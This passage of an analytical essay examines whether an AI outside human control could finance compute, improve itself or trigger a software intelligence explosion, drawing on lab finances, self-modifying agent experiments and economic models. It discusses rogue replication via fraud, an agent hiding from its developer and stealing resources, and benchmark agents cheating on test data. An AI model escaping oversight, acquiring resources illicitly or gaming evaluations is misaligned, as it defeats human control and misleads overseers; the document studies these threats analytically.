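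Reinforcement learning is usually part of the final run, but each operation costs more than in pretraining. The model has to generate attempts to be scored, and generating text uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in one part of their article and 1% to 10% in another. At 10%, the same number of operations would cost four times as much as at 40%.

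Epoch AI has broken down total spending at three companies in 2025. The MiniMax figures cover nine months and the Z.ai figures six.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Research compute was the largest item at all three companies. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Staff made up a larger share of costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study, which attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff, 47% to 67% to hardware and 2% to 6% to energy. However, that study covered individual models, while the table covers whole companies, including their sales staff.

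None of these breakdowns has a separate line for data. The compute used to generate artificial data counts as research compute, while payments for licensed text or for people to write and grade examples presumably fall under other costs. Data spending could therefore be substantial without appearing in the table.

Data centres are the largest expense for their owners. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A laboratory can avoid most of the initial cost by renting, but only if someone else has already built a data centre with spare capacity. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

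### How quickly computing power is growing

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September, not counting cooling and other equipment. If each H100 and its share of the server needs about 1.3 kilowatts, the 320,000 chips in the 90-day run would use about 420 megawatts, a little under half of Colossus 2's supply.

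Some laboratories' budgets are growing faster than the world's computing capacity. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it spends $1.4 billion in less than two weeks. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion. Anthropic doesn't say how much went to final training runs. If their share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, they would have cost about $600 million to $1.3 billion over the six months, possibly for several models.

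The leading laboratories don't control most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half. An outsider could in principle find enough chips elsewhere for a frontier training run, but most of those chips already have owners and paying customers.

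### How laboratories pay

Revenue now covers most of Anthropic's running costs. Nolan reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

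Investors have given Anthropic far more money than it has used. By October, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both had promised more on certain conditions (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*). In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Together with a private sale, this raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

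Anthropic also leases chips, which spares it from buying them or borrowing the full price itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion deal for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Investors lend to a separate company set up for the deal, which buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

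Lenders were willing to provide the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Part of the difference is because the unprotected lenders are repaid last.

Lenders provided a further $15.2 billion in debt for five data centres in the same expansion, with Google covering part of the risk. Anthropic had announced this programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. That seems right for 2026, but it depends on continued growth and on suppliers that profit from the chips they help to finance.

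The financial risks are large even for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its spending commitments total about $895 billion. Dario Amodei has said that if growth arrived a year later than expected, "then you go bankrupt."

### Whether money is the limit

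Capital does not seem to be the main constraint on the leading laboratories. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, but it said in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve. Turning money into computing power takes time, because someone has to find a site with a large power connection, get permits, build the data centre and install the chips.

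An AI agent hiding from its developer might steal money or computing time, but it would have a hard time borrowing $34.5 billion at 5.75%. Anthropic's lenders rely on signed leases, machines they can seize, and guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and the agent could offer none of these.

Chinese laboratories are a better test of how much money and chips each matter, because they have legitimate businesses but restricted access to the best hardware. For some years, several got around the restrictions by training abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in south-east Asian data centres, which US rules allowed at the time.

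A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a century to complete the run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Operators already supplying such customers have until February to get a licence, and US officials will decide case by case.

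The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. An unnamed person familiar with the company said Moonshot expected the gap to grow to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing capacity, and that China didn't have enough to make up the difference. Moonshot was trying to rent computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

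One anonymous source estimated the effect on Moonshot, assuming a complete loss of access that hasn't happened yet. But the estimate suggests that a company that can pay for chips may still be unable to get them. The predicted effect is a delay to new models, not an end to them. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model that would have matched the leading models on time but was released six months late would have a horizon about a third as long as those of the leading models at its release.

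The pressure varies between companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US bans and trains its models in China. Z.ai and DeepSeek have also worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

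Despite these costs, open-weight labs, with Chinese companies in the lead, are only months behind the best models. In 2025, Epoch AI expected any frontier capability to be widely available within a year of appearing. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the size of the gap has little to do with budgets.

One reason is that companies behind the leaders can skip many of the failed experiments, which makes their models cheaper to develop. They can learn from published research which ideas work, or train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly because US companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits design changes.

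The gap is also small partly because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad before November, so it is weak evidence of how they will do without those chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, while measures against distillation would sooner affect the smaller updates between flagship releases. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers' systems.

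## Whether an AI outside a laboratory could improve itself

An AI outside a laboratory could become more capable without a full training run, which is the most expensive method. It could rewrite the software around its model, retrain a model that anyone can download, or learn from a stronger model's answers. Chips for a full run are hard to get. Chinese laboratories struggle to get enough even with staff, customers and leases, all of which the AI would start without.

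### Rewriting the scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own. This requires no training, so the agent pays only for the inference it uses to write and test each new version.

The best-known experiment of this kind, now more than a year old, is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The researchers named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so they tested each change instead.

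Their system kept an archive of agents. In each round it picked one, favouring agents with high scores and few working descendants. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the agent had failed and suggested an improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. About half of the new versions could still edit code, and these joined the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models' weights never changed, but the agent had learned to view and change parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

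Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system to see which parts mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, only the latest agent kept | 23% | 14% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

On SWE-bench, the original agent could write most of the useful changes itself, so 19 of the 30 points came without any recursion. The other 11 points suggest that improved agents were better at making further improvements. That difference is uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot. Choosing the top scorer from many agents also overstates its ability, which may be why the Polyglot score fell from 38% on the sample to 30.7% on the full test.

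The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which a small business could afford. It produced an agent that roughly matched the best open-source agent built by people, which scored 51% on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the system can do.

Several successors change the original design but keep the model the same. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent can also edit the procedure it uses to propose changes to itself.

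A September test gives a clearer idea of where the gains stop. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave four models a 49-line scaffold and let each one rewrite it five times. In every round, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records of its attempts and edited the scaffold. Xu compared each model's results on new tasks in its rewritten scaffold with its results in Codex or Claude Code, which company engineers built.

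| Model | 49-line scaffold | Its own scaffold | Engineers' scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The two stronger models gained about five points and matched the engineers' work. Many of the gains came from fixing basic faults. For example, the starting scaffold didn't limit the length of command output, so a very long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. On five further benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold raised its average by about 12 points, but most of that came from one benchmark where this fault was common. On the other four, the gain averaged 1.6 points and could have been due to chance. An agent that already runs in a good scaffold would have much less to gain.

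GPT-5.6 Luna made itself worse. To save space, its scaffold deleted old parts of the record, including users' requests. Runs then took longer because Luna lacked information it needed. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the record further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

Xu's procedure accepted any new version that ran, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine scored each one. An agent that makes mistakes needs a reliable way to test its changes to itself, or errors will build up through self-modification too.

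### Whether the scaffold is part of the "self"

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a model's weights together with its scaffold. By this definition, an agent that rewrites its scaffold has changed itself. Rewriting the scaffold would not meet Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to develop its own successor.

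In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to, and argues that any self-improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement about what counts as better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the programming tests that supplied this signal, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing which agents to build on. If the "self" includes everything that produced the improvement, much of it was outside the agent's control.

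Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, thinks scaffold changes deserve more attention from regulators. He argues that improvement with a fixed model must eventually reach a ceiling, but that progress need not slow steadily before then. A rewritten scaffold might make new kinds of changes possible, and a rule that applied only to retraining would not cover them. He proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it.

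Xu's results count slightly against the idea that an AI outside a laboratory could improve itself. The agents could change anything in their scaffolds, but they concentrated on the same few mechanisms. None added long-term memory or subagents, although the instructions mentioned both. They had only five rounds, however, which may have been too few.

Improvements to an agent's scaffold matter when judging what it can do today, because an agent that stops crashing on long tasks is more dangerous whether or not we call the change self-improvement. But an intelligence explosion would require the gains to continue, and in these experiments they stopped at about the level human engineers had already reached.

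### Retraining an open model

An agent that runs on a closed model can't edit its own weights, because they stay on the provider's computers. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can in principle fine-tune that model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Either kind can train another open model.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model with about two to four billion weights, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. They paired four such models with seven tests, for 28 combinations. Renting the chip cost up to about $30 for each combination.

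In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Google model better at programming. Claude started training it on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and later trained the model again on 30,000. The Google model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and Claude's own inference cost $4.62.

The next table gives the average score across all the combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent when Rank and colleagues published their results in March 2026. The two higher agent scores date from November.

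| Who trained the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody, pretraining only | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The models' makers | 51.1% |

Worked examples alone raised the average to 18.1%, so the earlier agents may mostly have taught the models how to format their answers. Better formatting can't explain much of the later gains. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a group of agents that choose training methods from a library of more than 300 papers and change one part of the procedure at a time to see what helps. The same model in Claude Code scored 31.7%. A better scaffold therefore made the model better at training other models, without changing its own weights.

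TrainExplorer scored 92% at writing correct requests to software tools, compared with 85% for the companies' own versions, but only 11% on competition mathematics, compared with their 29%. The companies had used far more computing time and needed models that were good at many things, whereas the agents had to improve only one score at a time.

Some agents in Rank and colleagues' experiment cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a version of the model that its makers had already trained. Such cheating can raise a benchmark score, but an agent that tried to improve itself this way would gain no new ability.

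The trained models were also much smaller than the models that trained them, whereas an agent improving itself would have to retrain a model of its own size. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a leading open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it uses at least 64 chips. At $2 an hour each, 64 chips cost about $3,000 a day. Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store the adjustments to the weights.

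A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain but weaker to begin with. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

Some recent systems change both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA* (2026) edits the scaffold until that stops helping and then trains the model. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the model analyzes its failures and proposes a new scaffold, and reinforcement learning then trains the model inside it. The retrained model proposes the next scaffold, using the tasks it never solved as a guide. This comes closest to an agent improving all of itself without a frontier training run. But like other reinforcement learning, it depends on a supply of tasks with checkable answers.

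### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can give a model abilities that would take far more computing power to discover by trial and error. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The main cost is often the teacher model's answers. If each of the 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long and cost $50 per million tokens, roughly the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the set would cost $200,000. Matching a frontier model takes far more. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. At the same assumed length and price, those messages would cost about $45 million, not including training.

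Hindustan Times compares a company that relies on distillation to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. A student model learns only what the teacher model's answers contain. It could go further with its own reinforcement learning, but that is the expensive step that distillation let it skip. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese AI, now three to six months behind, could fall almost twice as far behind without distillation.

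Providers can also limit how much data distillers collect from their models. Anthropic says new measures have reduced the amount by 90% to 99%, though it doubts that the effect will last. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill. An agent without a company behind it would presumably find the restrictions harder to overcome than a large firm would.

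An AI outside a laboratory may not need to improve itself, because laboratories keep releasing better open models and it could move its notes and scaffold to the newest one. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 short tasks. It did less well in a simulated 32-step attack, where the gap was about seven months.

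The agent would then become more capable without doing any training itself, but only as fast as other people released new models. Calling this self-improvement is a stretch, because the new model would have different weights and training and might not pursue the old one's aims.

### Income and the price of a frontier run

A full training run is the only one of these routes that could take an agent beyond every existing model, but it costs far more than the others. In 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire chips and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. As an illustration, it calculated that agents capturing 5% of the proceeds of one existing type of online fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

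METR estimated what competent agents might earn, but measured results from honest business are far lower. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a simulated year of running vending machines, and the shop that Andon Labs gave an agent to run lost money.

The table compares three incomes with the $1.4 billion price of a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, assuming that chips rent for $2 an hour and that the agent spends all its income on them.

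| Yearly income | H100s it could rent all year | Time to pay for the run |
|---|---|---|
| $11,182 | less than one | 125,000 years |
| $1 million | 57 | 1,400 years |
| $300 million | 17,000 | 4.7 years |

Even the last row is optimistic. It leaves no money for the agent's own inference or for experiments, and the model would be years out of date when training finished. If the agent matched OpenAI's ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final training, the whole project would cost about $14 billion and take 47 years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which means it spends $300 million in less than three days.

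The same $300 million would go much further on inference. At 64 chips per installation, 17,000 chips could run about 270 installations of a model like Kimi K3, each of which could serve many agents at once. METR's scenario is therefore a better argument that such an AI could copy itself many times than that it could build a smarter successor. The Hugging Face agents showed that large numbers of agents can be dangerous without any gain in intelligence.

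### What falling prices change

These comparisons use today's prices, and the price of AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

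The price decline is steepest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering some companies' losses, so part of the decline may come from this subsidy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five- to tenfold a year.

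Cheaper inference lets an agent with a fixed income make many more attempts at an attack, even if nobody ever trains a better model. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168. If the price of that ability also fell 13-fold in a year, the same run would cost about $13, and 300 attempts would cost about $4,000 instead of $50,000. This is only an illustration, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) did not include hacking among its five benchmarks.

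An ability can become cheaper to use while becoming more expensive to train. The cost of training a model depends on both its size and the amount of data, while the cost of running it depends mainly on its size. If a company halves the number of weights and compensates by training on four times as much text, each answer costs about half as much, but training costs twice as much. A small model's skill may also come from distillation from a large one, which someone had to pay to train first.

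Training an old model also takes less computing time than it used to. GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours in 2019, while the agent that Andrej Karpathy put to work on a comparable chatbot needed about 13. Better chips and better methods together produced this 400-fold reduction in roughly seven years, or a little over twofold a year. This is only one small model, and chip-hours on different chips don't cost the same, but the rate is far below 13-fold a year.

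If the cost of training a model as good as today's best fell threefold a year, a $1.4 billion training run would cost about $17 million after four years. If it fell 13-fold a year, the same run would cost about $49,000. Anyone who assumes that training costs fall as fast as the price of using AI will therefore greatly underestimate how long it would take an independent AI to afford its own frontier model.

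By then, the most advanced models will also have improved. The most expensive training run in 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, so the price of the largest run has roughly doubled each year. If that continued for four more years, the largest run would cost $22 billion, up from $1.4 billion. The agent with $17 million could train the equivalent of a 2026 model in 2030, but it could probably have downloaded a better model years earlier.

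Falling prices therefore help an outside AI catch up, but not get ahead of laboratories that benefit from the same savings and spend far more. How reassuring that is depends on what the AI would need in order to do harm. If it had to outwit defenders who used the newest models, being several months behind would be a lasting handicap. If it needed only a fixed level of skill, such as enough to break into software that nobody had updated, it could acquire that skill a few months after the leading laboratories did, without paying for any training.

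## Whether AI researchers can make up for limited compute

An AI inside a frontier laboratory doesn't have to raise $1.4 billion, because the company has already paid for the chips. Chan and colleagues think one developer could run millions of AI researchers, but these AIs would have to share the developer's chips and might soon spend most of their time waiting for results.

### Why research needs experiments

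Nobody can reliably work out from theory whether a change to a training method will improve a model, so researchers use chip time to test it. They usually train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the most promising tests at larger scales.

Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips equally, and an experiment uses one researcher's 100 chips for a day. If a million AI researchers shared the same chips, each would have a tenth of a chip, and the same experiment would take nearly three years. They could take turns instead, but then almost all of them would be waiting at any given moment.

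A larger workforce could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Sceptics reply that this helps only up to a point. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more experiments.

### The production function

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

*Y* = [*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

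Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more compute. *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other.

Economists often convert *ρ* to the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *σ* is 2, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to labour leads a company to use about 2% more compute per worker. When *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1 they are complements, and adding labour without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

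In the formula, if *ρ* is negative, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With *K* fixed at 1 and *α* at 0.5, the sum in brackets approaches 0.5, so *Y* can never exceed 0.5<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. That limit is 4 when *ρ* is −0.5 and 32 when *ρ* is −0.2. The table shows how much faster progress becomes as labour increases while compute stays the same.

| *ρ* | *σ* | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
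|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Raising *α*, the weight on compute, from 0.5 to 0.7 would also lower the limit for a *ρ* of −0.2 from 32 to 6. An efficient company divides its spending between compute and staff according to their weights. Z.ai and MiniMax both spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, so equal weights may be too optimistic, although those figures include final training runs and staff who do no research.

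Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research had the same elasticity, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today.

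### Davidson's objections to a hard ceiling

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

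Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of. A manufacturer might need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

He also objects that even with a fixed number of chips, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability when software becomes twice as efficient. A sceptic could answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these grow along with the models. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell, as the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

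That reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers and the total supply of compute both grew enormously over the same period. The history suggests that researchers can manage with fewer frontier-scale experiments, but it can't show how well they would do if their total compute stopped growing.

Davidson also considers any ceiling below ten implausible in itself. A ceiling of four, for example, would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress five times as fast as today. He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. He adds that progress could come from better scaffolds, better data or very small experiments, and that it would be enough for any one of these routes to avoid the bottleneck.

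Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages, because values of *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by the formula, the difference is already threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as software gains within one year that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

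### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, this would suggest the two are good substitutes.

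When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the ordinary way, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they instead counted the frontier-scale experiments each company could run, they estimated −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

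An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. The ratio of compute to staff has changed a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. Each frontier-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs the same number per employee, so the elasticity is zero.

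The right way to measure how much compute limits AI research depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. If tests on small models predict what will happen in large ones, cheaper chips let researchers run many more useful experiments. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the most advanced ones, their experiments become more expensive with each new generation.

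The results count somewhat against the ordinary measure, because if raw compute were what mattered, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. But the frontier estimate depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changed in their data, whereas Davidson believes it fell. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research.

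Both economists later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which laboratories would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Using AI labour instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

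If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion could happen only if improvements got easier to find as software advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

### Returns to research effort

Even if labour can replace compute, progress will speed up only if improvements don't become too hard to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets the threshold at more than one doubling of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort.

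Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last, but 18% less time. If *r* is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much work and 35% more time. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

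Eth and Davidson compare how fast software efficiency and the number of human researchers have grown. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the doubling time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The cost of running models halved every 3.6 months, partly because chips got cheaper and companies accepted lower margins. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubled about every six months for both training and running models, and conclude that it probably grew faster than the number of researchers.

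Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a numerical estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from data on image recognition, which they consider the best available, and make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
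| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and other gains after pretraining | 4.0 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 and give a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. But the first adjustment alone doubles the estimate, and they based its size partly on small experiments and partly on studies of human productivity. Without it, *r* would be about 0.9 even before the final reduction, and progress would slow down.

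Methods that work only at large scale could be a serious obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If better algorithms need ever larger training runs to be useful, a laboratory with fixed compute could have excellent ideas but too little compute to use them. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for the gap, that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing.

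In 2026 Davidson wrote that holding training compute constant might halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and therefore *r*, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". His earlier estimate of 1.2 already included a reduction from 3.0 to 1.7 for much the same reason, so halving it would partly count the effect twice. Even so, a small error in the estimate could put *r* below 1.

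Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted another economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but rising costs alone aren't enough to determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

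### How large the speed-up could be

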